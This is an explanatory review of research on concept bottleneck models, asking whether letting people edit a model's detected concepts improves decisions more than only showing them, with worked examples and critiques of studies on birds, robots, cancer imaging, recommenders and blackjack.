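# Concept explanations people can only read and concept explanations people can edit: which helps more?

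## What it means to see a concept explanation and to act on one

A concept explanation lists the human-understandable features, or concepts, that an AI system detected in an input while making its prediction. For a photograph of a bird, the list might include a striped chest and a white throat. For an email, it might include time pressure or a request to reply. Some interfaces only display the list next to the predicted label. Others also let people correct the list, for instance by adding stripes the system missed, and then show the label that follows from the changed list. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) observe in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* that researchers generally regard the ability to edit concepts as an improvement, but few user studies have tested whether people decide better with it. Whether editing concepts helps people more than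 only seeing them is still an open question.

Most of the relevant experiments use concept bottleneck models. The idea is older, but its current name and form come from *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020). The literature has grown quickly since then, and *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 100 works.

### From input to concepts to label

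A concept bottleneck model has two parts. The concept encoder, g, takes the input x and outputs a vector c with one number for each concept. The task predictor, f, takes only c and outputs the label, so the whole model computes f(g(x)). The encoder is typically a large neural network that nobody can read directly, while the predictor is often a weighted sum. Showing people the concepts therefore helps explain how the model gets from concepts to the label, but not how it gets from the input to the concepts.

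An intervention changes the concept vector between the model's two parts. The model computes c = g(x), someone replaces one or more entries of c to give an edited vector c′, and the model reruns f to output f(c′). The encoder does not rerun and no weights change, so the edit does not affect the output for the next input. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) gives an example from skin images, in which a detector reports dots on unmarked skin and the user sets that concept to 0. The paper distinguishes this from editing the raw input, for instance by digitally enhancing faint dots until the detector picks them up.

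An intervention also changes only a value inside the model, as Koh and colleagues stress. If someone lowers the model's value for swelling in a knee x-ray task, the new output shows how the model uses swelling but gives no evidence about what would happen to the patient's arthritis if a doctor treated the swelling.

The following small example uses invented numbers, but its concepts and encoding follow the model that Bogani and colleagues built to tell Le Conte's sparrows from Savannah sparrows. Each concept value runs from -1 (absent) to +1 (present). The predictor multiplies each value by a weight and adds the results to get a score s. It then uses the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(-s)), to convert s into the probability that the bird is a Savannah sparrow. Positive weights favour Savannah and negative weights favour Le Conte's. There is no constant term, so a score of 0 means a probability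 of 0.5.

| Concept | Weight | Detected value | Contribution | Contribution after editing striped chest to +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striped chest | +2 | -0.2 | -0.40 | +2.00 |
| White throat | +1 | 0.6 | +0.60 | +0.60 |
| Warm-coloured chest | -1.5 | 0.5 | -0.75 | -0.75 |
| Score | | | -0.55 | 1.85 |
| Probability of Savannah | | | 0.37 | 0.86 |

Before the edit, the model predicts Le Conte's sparrow. The encoder gives the "stripes" concept a slightly negative score, and because the scale is centred on zero, that score counts as evidence against Savannah sparrow. A person who can see stripes on the bird sets the concept to +1, and the prediction changes to Savannah sparrow.

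The edit replaces an uncertain value of -0.2 with full certainty, which moves the score by 2.4 points. In the interface that Bogani and colleagues built, a click sends a concept to the opposite extreme and a second click restores the detected value. They chose this so that participants would not have to interpret intermediate values, which make little sense for a concept like a striped chest. People can therefore overturn a detection but not strengthen one, so someone who is certain that the throat is white cannot raise its value from 0.6 to 1.

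The same interface shows each concept as a blue box if the model detected it and a grey box if it did not, so it does not show how strong the detection was. A second invented bird has values of -0.1, 0.9 and 0.2. Its boxes are the same colours as the first bird's, grey for striped chest and blue for the other two. But its score is 0.4 and its probability of Savannah is 0.60, so the model gives it the opposite label. The study's instructions warned participants that this could happen, but it still limits how much anyone can learn about the model from the boxes alone.

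This account assumes that everything the model uses passes through the concepts. Knab and colleagues formally require the label to be independent of the input, given the concepts. If the concept set is incomplete, information that matters for the task either gets lost at the bottleneck or leaks through it in a form that people cannot interpret. Leakage matters particularly for editing. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) reports that models that scored higher on its measure of representation integrity gained more accuracy from correct edits and lost more from incorrect ones. A model that partly bypasses its concepts would respond weakly even to a perfect correction, so if an experiment found no benefit from editing such a model, the result might be weak evidence about the people who did the editing.

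### Four levels of support

Experimenters can offer people four levels of help with the same task:

- **No support:** the person works alone.
- **Label-only support:** the person sees the model's predicted label.
- **Static concepts:** the person sees the label and the detected concepts.
- **Editable concepts:** the person sees the same display and can also change the concepts and watch the label update.

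Bogani and colleagues used all four levels and assigned each participant to one. Comparing no support with label-only support measures the value of the advice. Static concepts add the list to the same advice, so comparing them with label-only support measures what people gain from reading the concepts. Editable concepts start with the same advice and list but add the controls, so comparing them with static concepts measures the effect of adding the controls.

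Many claims about interactive explanations rest on comparing people who can edit concepts with people who see only a label. If those who can edit do better, the whole gain could come from seeing the list of concepts, and a simpler read-only display would have helped as much. Only a comparison with people who can read the concepts but not edit them can show whether editing adds anything.

This comparison measures the effect of offering controls, which some people will never touch, so averaging over everyone in the editable group understates what editing does for those who edit. Dropping the people who never edited creates another problem, because those who remain chose to edit and may be more careful in general. The controls also come with extra instructions. Bogani and colleagues asked participants with editable concepts to adjust the features to match their own assessment, even when they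 agreed with the label. Following that request means looking at the bird feature by feature. People with a static display might look just as closely if asked to, so part of any advantage for editing could come from closer attention.

### How a concept display could help

One use of a concept display is to inform people about the input. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) treats an explanation as an additional signal for a decision-maker, and the signal's value depends on whether it improves decisions. The paper formally defines an explanation as a function of the model's input features and prediction, so a list of concepts contains nothing about the bird that was not already in the photograph. The list can still help someone who would have overlooked the throat or did not know to look at it. An experienced birder should gain much less.

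The list also lets people check whether the model identified the concepts in the input correctly. If the box for striped chest is grey but the stripes are plainly visible, the person has a reason to doubt the label. This only works if people can sometimes judge the concepts better than the model can. It works less well when the concepts are vague, since two careful readers may disagree about whether an email has an "operational tone".

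A static display offers both of these benefits. But someone who spots the missed stripes and knows that stripes favour Savannah can work out only which way the mistake pushed the label, not whether it was large enough to change it. With the weight of 2 in the example above, correcting the mistake flips the label. With a weight of 0.1, the same correction would leave the score at -0.05 and the label at Le Conte's. The boxes would look identical in both cases, but an edit would reveal the difference at once.

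Editing lets people probe the model by changing a concept, even a correct one, to see how the model responds. In the example, switching off the warm-coloured chest gives a score of 1.7 and a probability of 0.85, which flips the label. Switching off the white throat gives a probability of 0.10 and leaves the label unchanged. A person who is unsure whether the chest counts as warm-coloured now knows that the prediction depends on that judgment. Knab and colleagues describe the same use, asking what a model would predict if a room were less bright.

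Editing also allows people to correct the model. In an illustration from Knab and colleagues, a model wrongly detects a bed in a photograph of a living room. The user changes the bed's strength from 0.8 to 0, and the prediction becomes "living room". Correction should help most when people can recognise concepts but struggle to combine them. For example, someone identifying a species may see a striped chest but not know how to weigh it against a warm-coloured one. They can enter what they see and let the model combine the evidence. The revised prediction is of little use to someone who could have named the species from the stripes alone.

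Probing and correcting are hard for an observer to tell apart because both involve the same action. Participants in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) moved sliders between 0 and 1. The researchers counted an edit as error correction if the person changed the concept only once for that input and moved it to within 0.1 of either end. They counted every other edit as "feature adjustment", which covers both exploration and cases where the person was unsure. This rule is reasonable, but the researchers had to infer motives from slider movements, so they would count a single full swing made out of curiosity as a correction and miss a real correction that stopped at 0.85.

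Editing brings a risk that static concepts do not. A person who already suspects a bird is a Savannah sparrow can switch off the "warm-coloured chest" concept, see the label change, and take the change as support, even though it only reflects their own guess. Wrong edits made in good faith do similar damage because the predictor cannot reject them.

So if editable concepts do better than static ones, the gain has to come from probing, correcting, or the closer look at the input that editing encourages.

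### What the studies measure

Studies of these interfaces report several outcomes that are easy to mistake for one another.

The accuracy of the model after edits is the share of inputs for which f(c′) is the right label. It measures the model's labels, which can differ from the ones people choose. A person may fix a concept, see the right label appear, and choose the other one anyway. Someone may also try changing a few concepts, leave them at values that give the wrong label, and still answer correctly. In a simulated correction, a program fills in the recorded true values, so no person's edits or decisions affect this accuracy.

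Team accuracy is the share of final decisions that people get right with the model's help. It is usually the most important outcome for a decision aid, although it does not show how people reached their decisions. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on reliance, 16 of which reported the accuracy of final decisions.

Agreement is the share of decisions in which the person chooses the label the model predicted. Furby and colleagues call it alignment and argue that people who agree with a model on a large share of inputs can be said to trust it. Raees and Papangelis object to such interpretations because agreement does not reflect whether the advice was right.

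Editing makes agreement harder to define because the model may give more than one label. Furby and colleagues report agreement with the first label, the last label and those in between, as well as an overall figure that counts a match with any of them. In a task with two possible labels, an edit that flips the prediction guarantees an overall match, whatever the person answers. Comparing the overall figure between people who edited and people who did not would therefore favour the editors simply because edits can add labels to match. Measuring agreement with the first label avoids this problem.

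Over-reliance means following the model when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Measuring either requires splitting the decisions by whether the model was correct. The model is usually wrong on a minority of items, so estimates of over-reliance are based on fewer decisions and are noisier than overall accuracy. In Bogani and colleagues' study, each participant saw ten items, and the model misclassified only two.

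Researchers measure confidence and stated trust with questionnaires. Bogani and colleagues asked for a confidence rating after every classification. At the end, participants with AI support also rated eight statements about the system, such as "I am wary of the system". Confidence concerns the person's own answer and trust concerns the model, so one can rise while the other falls. A higher rating is not necessarily better for either. For example, someone who has just found that the model misread several concepts ought to trust it less. Raees and Papangelis conclude that such impressions do not necessarily show whether people rely on AI appropriately, partly because people may report high trust in a system simply for agreeing with them.

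Agreement and team accuracy can move in opposite directions. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two groups each make 100 decisions between two labels, and the model is right in 75 of them.

| | Interface A | Interface B |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the model when it is right | 60 of 75 | 63 of 75 |
| Overrides the model when it is wrong | 20 of 25 | 10 of 25 |
| Agreement | 65% | 78% |
| Over-reliance | 20% | 60% |
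| Team accuracy | 80% | 73% |

People with interface B agreed with the model more often and made more mistakes. They gained three correct decisions by accepting good advice but lost ten by accepting bad advice. Researchers who measured success by agreement would recommend the worse interface.

Real displays can shift behaviour in a similar way. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's separate assessments of the photographs and the technical specifications. Like static concepts, these assessments are intermediate judgments that people can see but not change, although the display did not show concepts. Participants who saw them were more willing to accept the advice, whether or not it was right. They followed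 correct advice more often (74.7% against 69.8%) and overrode wrong advice less often (35.8% against 41.9%).

Team accuracy still rose by about two percentage points because most of the advice was correct, though the increase was not statistically significant. In a two-label task, team accuracy is the rate of following correct advice multiplied by the share of advice that is correct, plus the rate of overriding wrong advice multiplied by the share that is wrong. If the AI had been right only half the time and people had behaved the same way, the same display would have lowered team accuracy slightly, from 55.9% to 55.3%. It would have made no difference if the AI had been right about 55% of the time. An interface that only makes people follow advice more often can therefore look helpful in one experiment and harmful in another, depending on how accurate the model is.

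## Correcting concepts to improve the model's own answer

Researchers can test one benefit of editing without recruiting anyone, by simulating corrections to a model's concepts and measuring how many more labels it gets right. These tests provide the strongest evidence for editing, and some of the gains are large. But they provide little evidence about what happens when the person making the corrections makes mistakes.

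### Simulated correction

Koh and colleagues were the first to study such corrections systematically, using two tasks. In one, a model graded the severity of knee osteoarthritis from x-rays on a four-step scale, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. In the other, a model sorted bird photographs into 200 species, using 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour. They imagined experts fixing the model's mistakes, but tested the idea with a program they called an oracle.

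For the x-rays, the program corrected the concepts in a fixed order that the researchers had chosen using separate data. Correcting two of the ten concepts cut the root mean squared error, a measure of how far predicted grades fall from true ones, from above 0.4 to about 0.3. An ordinary neural network that predicted the grade without concepts had an error of 0.44, so the concept model was about as good before any correction and clearly better after two.

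Before any corrections, the bird models mislabelled 20% to 24% of the photographs, depending on how the researchers trained them, against 17.5% for an ordinary network. The program corrected related attributes together, so one query about wing colour covered every wing-colour attribute. Accuracy improved substantially, but only after the program corrected several groups. It picked the groups at random, so many of its queries were probably irrelevant to the bird in question.

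Training also affected how much the corrections helped. Koh and colleagues found that a task predictor trained on true concept values made better use of corrections than predictors trained on the encoder's imperfect outputs, but did slightly worse without them. They also trained one x-ray model to prioritize predicting the grade far above predicting the concepts, and giving it true concept values slightly increased its error. That model's own concept values no longer matched the concepts they were named after.

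The bird results probably overstate how much editing helps. The original attribute labels were noisy, so the researchers took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data had black wings, they recorded black wings for every crow. Each "true value" therefore described the species rather than the individual bird, so every correction also revealed something about the answer. Koh and colleagues call these results optimistic for this reason and because real experts make mistakes.

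The x-ray test is more realistic, since most of the true values came from a single radiologist's reading. Koh and colleagues took the result as a hint that a radiologist and a model might do better together than either alone, but said it would take careful human studies to show this. Radiologists also use these concepts to assign the grade, so the program was giving the model the main information that determines the answer.

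Researchers still commonly test editing this way. In *Less Annotation, More Interpretation*, Ma and Gilhuijs (2026) built concept bottleneck models for three cancer imaging tasks, aiming to reduce the number of images radiologists must label with concepts. In models trained with concept labels for 10% of patients, they replaced every wrong concept prediction with the recorded label. They measured diagnostic performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model gives a random malignant case a higher score than a random benign one.

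| Task | AUC before correction | AUC after correction | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masses in mammograms | 0.825 | 0.836 | 0.011 |
| Calcifications in mammograms | 0.767 | 0.801 | 0.034 |
| Nodules in lung scans | 0.764 | 0.903 | 0.139 |

Correcting every concept perfectly barely improved the model's answers for masses. The gain for nodules was much larger, perhaps because the nodule model was the worst at detecting its concepts and so had more mistakes to fix. The nodules' malignancy labels and most of their concepts also came from radiologists' ratings, so correct concepts may predict those labels unusually well. Ma and Gilhuijs call the test an oracle analysis because it assumes someone already knows which concept predictions are wrong.

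*Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) replaces the list of concepts with text. One model writes captions for an image, a filter removes any class names, and a second model predicts the label from the captions alone. The researchers took the 20 classes that the system most often got wrong in each of three datasets. They added to each caption the phrase that ranked highest as evidence for the image's true class. Accuracy rose by 12.2 points for flowers, 13.0 for everyday objects and 13.8 for birds (from 41.7% to 55.5%).

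A program, not a person, made these changes, although the paper calls them "human intervention". The program chose each phrase by looking up the right answer, and added it whether or not the photograph showed the feature. This is closer to giving the model a hint than to correcting a misreading. The test confirms that changing the text changes the prediction, but someone who does not know the species would not know which phrase to add.

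All of these tests assume that the corrector knows which concepts are wrong and what their true values are. A person using a decision aid has to check both correct and incorrect concepts to find the mistakes, and can misjudge any of them.

### Correctors who make mistakes

The robot experiments in *Measuring What Matters* make neither assumption. The task is to classify pictures of fictional robots as "Glorps" or "Drents" from features such as the shape of the head or feet. The researchers designed it to suit decision support, since people can check these features by looking but cannot easily tell the robot's type. They also wrote the rule that links features to types, so they knew exactly which concepts mattered.

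In each test, the corrector reviewed up to one, up to three, or all of the concepts that the model was uncertain about. The researchers compared three correctors: one that was always right, a simulated expert who was right 80% of the time on every concept, and a large language model that looked at the image. They also compared three models with different concepts. The first had every concept in the true rule. The second had the list that annotators would draw up from a limited sample, which covered only six of the ten foot shapes. The third used the same list, but CLIP, a model that matches images with text, supplied the concept labels for training. The table gives the accuracy of the concept bottleneck model in each case. An ordinary neural network without concepts reached 88%.

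| Concepts | Corrector | No correction | Up to 1 | Up to 3 | All uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Perfect | 84.5% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| Complete | Simulated expert | 84.5% | 88.6% | 86.6% | 86.0% |
| Complete | Language model | 84.5% | 83.9% | 83.5% | 83.6% |
| Incomplete | Perfect | 77.6% | 83.5% | 84.5% | 85.7% |
| Incomplete | Simulated expert | 77.6% | 81.8% | 81.8% | 80.5% |
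| Incomplete | Language model | 77.6% | 80.5% | 80.7% | 80.3% |
| Labelled by CLIP | Perfect | 71.9% | 60.8% | 57.3% | 53.6% |
| Labelled by CLIP | Simulated expert | 71.9% | 57.6% | 53.2% | 52.3% |
| Labelled by CLIP | Language model | 71.9% | 59.1% | 56.2% | 53.3% |

With complete concepts and a perfect corrector, one correction is enough for the model to outperform the ordinary network by a wide margin. With the simulated expert, the model only slightly outperforms it, and further corrections undo more than half of the gain.

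A simple calculation suggests why. If a person enters their own value for a concept regardless of what the model detected, that concept becomes as accurate as the person. The first correction probably goes to a concept that the model detects badly, so a person who is right 80% of the time clearly improves it. Later corrections are more likely to reach concepts that the model already gets right more than 80% of the time. The bird models that Koh and colleagues built got about 97% of attributes right, which leaves about four wrong per photograph. Someone who was 80% accurate and re-entered all 112 attributes would leave about 22 wrong.

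However, a corrector's average accuracy is not enough to tell whether it will help. The language model and the simulated expert both got about 80% of the concepts right, but the expert delivered 42% of the gain that perfect corrections would have brought, and the language model only 11%. The difference came from one concept, whether the robot had knees. The model's own detector did no better than chance on knees, so this concept needed correcting most often, but the language model did no better than chance either. When the researchers swapped the two correctors' answers for knees alone, their results swapped too. A corrector needs to be right about the concepts that the model being corrected gets wrong, so a person who is confused by the same images as that model will add little.

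Correcting concepts cannot fix every error, because the model's list may lack a concept it needs. With the incomplete list, 40% of the test robots had a foot shape that the model had no concept for. Even after every listed concept was corrected perfectly, the model was right on only 77% of those robots, compared with 92% of the rest. Its accuracy never reached that of the ordinary network.

The results for the CLIP-labelled concepts are more worrying, because even true values made the model much less accurate. To find out why, the researchers replaced each of the model's concept probabilities with the same probability rounded to yes or no. This added no information about the robot, but accuracy fell by a similar amount. The model had been relying on information that leaked through fine differences in its concept scores, and any edit removes those differences. The researchers saw the same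 drop on two real datasets. Such a model's concepts might look reasonable on a display, but a careful user who corrected them would make its predictions worse.

Newer designs that pass extra image information to the task predictor did not solve the problem. One, ProbCBM, gives each concept a detailed representation drawn from the image, and a correction replaces it with a standard one for "present" or "absent". If the detector never learned to recognise the concept, the two standard versions are nearly identical, so the correction removes image information and adds almost none. On the incomplete list, up to three perfect corrections lowered this model's accuracy from 86.1% to 83.3%.

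Developers can also make editing less useful by accident. In a further test, the researchers stopped the model from using the knee concept, as a developer might reasonably do given how badly the model detected it. This made the model more accurate before any corrections, but correcting every concept then added only 1 to 2 points, compared with about 8 for the original model. After corrections, the original model was more accurate. A team that chose between the two models by their accuracy before corrections would have chosen the one that users' corrections improve less.

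Checking concepts also takes time. In a second benchmark from the same paper, a model checks completed Sudoku boards and passes uncertain ones to a person, who can verify individual rows, columns and blocks. On clear images, the basic concept model handled 79.8% of boards by itself. Verifying up to three concepts on each uncertain board raised this to 84.0%, and verifying all 27 raised it to 88.5%. After subtracting the effort of checking, the share of work saved was 81.9% with up to three checks and 74.5% with all 27, although the latter figure varied widely between training runs. If this pattern holds for other tasks, an interface should direct people to a few doubtful concepts rather than the whole list.

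### Edits by real people

Fewer studies have people make the edits, and several of those involve a different kind of edit. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) describes how to turn an existing neural network into a concept bottleneck model. In its user study, people could delete the link between a concept and a class. Unlike an intervention, this changes how the model classifies every later image.

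The researchers built nine models with misleading training data. In one, every training photograph of a keyboard also showed a cat, while the test photographs had no cats. For each model, 30 volunteers, mostly from machine learning research and practice, saw the ten concepts that counted most in favour of the affected class and chose which to remove. They did not see the models' accuracy until they had finished all nine. On average, they removed 3.65 concepts and took 34 seconds per model.

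Accuracy on the affected class rose from 0.620 to 0.719 when volunteers removed concepts. Removing the same number at random lowered it to 0.604, so the gain came from the volunteers' judgment. Choosing concepts using the test data raised accuracy to 0.740, only slightly better than the volunteers, and retraining the model on such data raised it to 0.824. Each of the 30 volunteers improved the models on average, but only eight improved every model. This is good evidence that people can spot concepts that should not influence a label. Doing so requires only general knowledge, such as knowing that a keyboard can appear without a cat.

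Midavaine, Cánez Ildefonso and colleagues (2024) could not reproduce the benefit in *[Re] On the Reproducibility of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*. Removing the concepts people chose lowered accuracy from 0.822 to 0.733, slightly below the 0.741 from random removal. Choosing concepts with the help of the test data also lowered it, to 0.747, so the volunteers' choices are unlikely to explain the drop. The unedited models were also far more accurate than the original ones (0.822 against 0.620). The misleading concepts had probably done little harm, in which case removing concepts mostly took away useful evidence. Together, the two studies suggest that this kind of editing helps when a model has a serious flaw that people can recognise, and can hurt otherwise.

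The largest gains from edits by real people come from recommendations. In *Editable User Profiles for Controllable Text Recommendations*, Mysore, Jasim and colleagues (2023) built a system that recommends papers using a profile of a researcher's interests, written as a list of readable concepts. Users can add concepts, rename them, or switch them on or off. Twenty computer science researchers used the system for 20 to 25 minutes each and saved the papers that interested them. The team scored each list of recommendations by how near the top the saved papers appeared. After the participants edited their profiles, the scores rose by 20% to 47%, depending on the measure.

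The same people also used a comparison system with no concepts, in which they could only exclude papers from the set it used to infer their interests. Its scores rose by 18% to 40%. The concept system's gains were slightly larger, but the difference was not statistically significant. So the study shows that people can improve their recommendations by giving feedback, but not that feedback through concepts works better than simpler feedback. The study had no condition for either system in which people looked through further recommendations without changing anything, so part of both gains could come from people working out what they wanted as they went along.

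The study's design may hide some of the benefit of concepts, because the "before" score already includes some corrections. Users of the concept system corrected their profiles before they saw any recommendations, deleting about five concepts and adding about one on average. When they later adjusted recommendations, they mostly switched concepts on or off (7.2 times on average) and seldom added one (0.68 times).

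Recommendation also suits editing unusually well because users are the authority on their own interests. If someone says they do not care about a topic, no recorded true value can prove them wrong, whereas a person correcting an x-ray model can be wrong about what the image shows. *Bridging Personalization and Control in Scientific Personalized Search* (2024) tested a slightly less favourable case, in which expert annotators edited existing profiles from a dataset to improve search results. The study used 45 queries, and the researchers note that a larger one may be needed to establish a significant improvement on one of their main measures.

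Even an authoritative edit helps only if it changes the model's output. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) examines a recommender that predicts ratings from a written profile of the user. The profile accounted for almost half of the variation in predicted ratings, but mainly by raising or lowering all of a user's ratings together, which leaves the ranking unchanged. The researchers then altered the model's internal representation until it indicated a complete reversal of the user's taste, strongly in favour of crime stories. On average, crime titles moved by at most 0.2 places in a list of 330. Someone who edited such a profile could see their stated interests change but get much the same recommendations. *CLEAR* (2026), which describes a deployed recommender with editable interests, treats this as a separate engineering problem and measures which parts of the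 system help to deliver what users ask for.

There is much less evidence from medicine. In *Interactive Medical Image Analysis with Concept-based Similarity Reasoning*, Huy, Tran and colleagues (2025) built a model that diagnoses chest x-rays by comparing parts of the image with stored examples of each concept. Users can reject a concept that the model wrongly detected, or draw boxes to show where it should look. The researchers tested these corrections with one medical student and one person without medical training, and asked for their help only when the model's two most likely diagnoses were close in likelihood.

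The model's average F1 score across the diagnoses started at 94.4 out of 100. It rose to 95.1 when the student rejected concepts, 94.7 when the student drew boxes, and 94.9 when the student did both. The non-expert, who could only draw boxes, raised it to 94.5. These differences are too small to rank the methods when each result comes from one person. The model also had little room to improve, so we can't tell from this study how much a student could help a weaker model.

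In a separate step, a doctor reviewed the model's 1,400 stored examples and discarded 14 that seemed irrelevant. Afterward, the model's strongest evidence for tuberculosis was inside the marked area of disease in 79.5% of cases, up from 60.9%, but its overall score dropped slightly, from 94.4 to 94.0. Huy and colleagues suggest that part of the original model's score may have come from shortcuts. If so, the edit made the model more trustworthy, even though it would count as a failure in a study that measured only correct labels.

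### Uncertain and disputed concepts

Simulated corrections use the recorded concept values as the truth, but many concepts do not have a clear true value. *Measuring What Matters* found that the concept labels in the bird dataset Koh and colleagues used were noisy, sometimes missing and partly subjective. The problem is common, since that dataset appears in 72 of the 123 papers on concept bottleneck models that the review covered. The model learned from one set of judgments about what counts as, say, a striped chest, so a user who judges differently will enter values that do not mean what they meant in training.

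People can also be unsure whether a concept is present, and many interfaces give them no way to express it. Suppose someone using the invented sparrow model is 60% sure that the bird has a striped chest. On the scale from -1 to +1, that belief corresponds to 0.2, which would make the probability of a Savannah sparrow 0.56. But an interface that allows only "present" or "absent" records their best guess as +1, which raises the probability to 0.86, so the model appears confident because of a guess the person barely believed. A slider would let people enter a value in between, if they could put a number on their doubt. An "unsure" button that keeps the model's own value would be easier to use, and would also limit the harm from correcting concepts that the model detects better than the person does.

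### Better labels and better decisions

In the classification studies above, the outcome was always the model's label. The volunteers who removed concepts never classified a photograph themselves, and the chest x-ray study scored the model's answers, not the medical student's. None of these results shows whether a person would accept the improved label or would have reached the right answer without it.

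A radiologist who can accurately judge bone spurs and joint narrowing, for instance, has nearly graded the knee already and may learn nothing from the model's corrected grade. The robot task is more promising because people can see the robot's parts but cannot easily tell its type. But the robot experiments involved no people and compared the corrected model only with an ordinary network working alone.

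## Playing blackjack with and without editable concepts

Furby and colleagues ran one of the first experiments in which people made decisions with an editable concept display, asking 104 people to play blackjack with advice from a concept bottleneck model. They concluded that showing people concepts without letting them edit has "a similar effect on task accuracy" to letting them edit. If that is right, designers could leave out the editing controls and lose very little accuracy. The same paper reports a smaller study with doctors, and Furby's doctoral thesis, *Interpreting Concept Models For Effective Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), gives more detail on both.

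### The game and the four displays

In blackjack, a player tries to get closer to 21 than the dealer without going over. At each move, participants could take another card, stop, or surrender the hand for a smaller loss. The model predicted the best move from concepts it detected in a picture of the table, such as the total of the player's cards, whether the player had an ace worth 11, and the dealer's first card. The researchers counted a move as correct if it matched a published strategy guide, so luck did not affect accuracy.

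Blackjack suits editing well. Anyone can check the concepts by adding up the cards, but working out the best move from them takes skill. However, the concepts tell careful players little that they can't already see in their hands.

The researchers trained an accurate model and a weak one. The accurate model got 99.8% of concepts right and chose the right move 98.9% of the time. They trained the weak model on pictures in which the aces and sevens looked different from those in the game, so it often misread hands with these cards. It got 96.4% of concepts right but chose the right move only 81.3% of the time. A few wrong concepts spoiled many of its suggestions, so players had good reason to correct the concepts.

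Each model came with four displays, making eight groups of 13 people:

- **Label-only support:** the suggested move.
- **Static concepts:** the suggested move and three concepts.
- **Editable concepts:** the suggested move and all the concepts, each with a slider.
- **Editable concepts with saliency maps:** the same display, plus images highlighting the parts of the picture that affected each concept.

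Everyone played their first game without the model and the next 14 with it. The paper does not say whether the researchers assigned people to groups at random. The static display has no sliders and shows fewer concepts than the editable ones, so either difference could explain a gap in results.

### What players gained from seeing concepts

Players with static concepts chose the right move more often than players who saw only the suggested move. The rates were 91.0% and 84.6% with the accurate model, and 81.4% and 78.1% with the weak model. Furby and colleagues report that the difference is statistically significant (p = .042), and it is the study's main evidence that displaying concepts improves decisions.

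The evidence is weaker than that p-value suggests. The test was one-tailed, so it could detect only an improvement in accuracy, not a decline. A two-tailed test would give a p-value of about .084, above the usual threshold of .05. The researchers also ran six such tests on the blackjack data without correcting for multiple testing. A standard correction would lower the threshold for each to about .008, and none of the six would pass. The printed averages and standard errors suggest that the test combined results from the two models. The gain with the weak model was smaller than its standard error, so most of the evidence comes from 26 people who used the accurate one.

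It is also unclear why the concepts helped. Players with static concepts agreed with the accurate model on 84.5% of moves, compared with 79.8% for players who saw only labels. With the weak model, the figures were 73.9% and 70.4%. Both models usually chose the right move, so players may have improved by following suggestions more often, not by getting better at telling good suggestions from bad ones. The paper does not report agreement separately for the weak model's right and wrong suggestions, which would help show whether this was the case.

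The study provides little evidence about the value of the AI's advice itself. Players chose the right move 74.4% of the time without the model and 83.6% with it, but they always played the game without it first, so some of the improvement could come from practice. The first figure is also imprecise because it is based on only one game per person.

Static concepts might also help people learn, so that they do better after the explanations are gone. *State2Explanation* (Das, Chernova and Kim, 2023) tested this with two other games. Participants played three scored games, spent time with an expert AI player whose moves came with or without explanations, then played three more scored games by themselves. The concepts described what a move achieved, and participants could not edit them. In Connect 4, for example, an explanation might recommend a column because it "provides center dominance and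 creates a three-in-a-row".

Among the 75 participants in the Connect 4 experiment, those who saw concept explanations improved more than those who saw no information about the AI's moves, only its chosen move, or its chosen move with numerical ratings of the alternatives. The comparison with the move-only group is the most useful because it shows that the concepts helped people beyond the advice itself. The system that matched explanations to moves chose the wrong explanation 13.9% of the time, but people learned about as much from its explanations as from ones that were always correct.

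The second experiment, with 105 participants, used Lunar Lander, a game in which players fire engines to land a spacecraft. The full concept explanations did not help here. An explanation could list four reasons for firing one engine, and similar lists followed in quick succession. People improved significantly more only when the researchers both removed less urgent concepts and combined repeated explanations into one. This suggests that a static display can fail by showing too much, although groups in both experiments averaged only 15 people.

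The scoring may also exaggerate what people learned. Das and colleagues averaged the rewards for each player's moves instead of counting wins, and they used the same reward functions they had used to train AI players. In Connect 4, they had assigned these rewards to the concepts themselves, so someone who had just read about three-in-a-rows could score higher by making more of them without winning more games. Still, the experiments give some independent evidence that people can benefit from concepts they only read.

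### How players used the sliders

Only 23 of the 52 blackjack players with sliders used them. All 52 together played 728 games with the model and edited concepts on 60 moves. Every game has at least one move, so they edited concepts on fewer than one move in twelve.

They made 243 edits on those 60 moves. The table separates decisive one-time changes, which Furby and colleagues counted as corrections, from all other edits.

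| Display and model | Moves edited | Edits | Corrections | Other edits | Edits that changed the suggested move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliders, accurate model | 14 | 55 | 11 | 44 | 8 |
| Sliders, weak model | 21 | 73 | 47 | 26 | 8 |
| Sliders and maps, accurate model | 6 | 29 | 0 | 29 | 5 |
| Sliders and maps, weak model | 19 | 86 | 25 | 61 | 8 |
| Total | 60 | 243 | 83 | 160 | 29 |

Players' edits depended on how accurate the model was. Corrections made up 72 of the 159 edits to the weak model, but only 11 of the 84 edits to the accurate one, which had few mistakes to correct. Over the 14 games, players made fewer and fewer edits when the model had read the cards correctly, but kept making about two per move when it had misread them. This suggests that players first explored how the model worked and later used the sliders mainly when they saw a mistake.

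Players' edits generally made the weak model's concepts more accurate. The share of concepts marked as present that really were present rose by 15 to 20%, and the model missed fewer concepts. For at least the first few edits, its suggested moves were no less accurate than before. This result is more realistic than those from simulated corrections because players had to find the mistakes themselves. But it covers only 40 moves, and very few of those had more than three edits.

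Players' edits tended to make the accurate model's concepts less accurate. On the moves that players chose to edit, the model's original suggestion was always right. After one to three edits, its suggestion was still right about 90% to 100% of the time. Some of these edits were probably experiments rather than corrections, so they do not necessarily show that people misread their cards.

Across both models, only 29 of the 243 edits changed the suggested move. Furby and colleagues think the models may have relied on different concepts from the ones players cared about. Another explanation is that many edits were too small to matter or changed concepts that were irrelevant to the hand. For example, the best move is often the same for several neighbouring totals.

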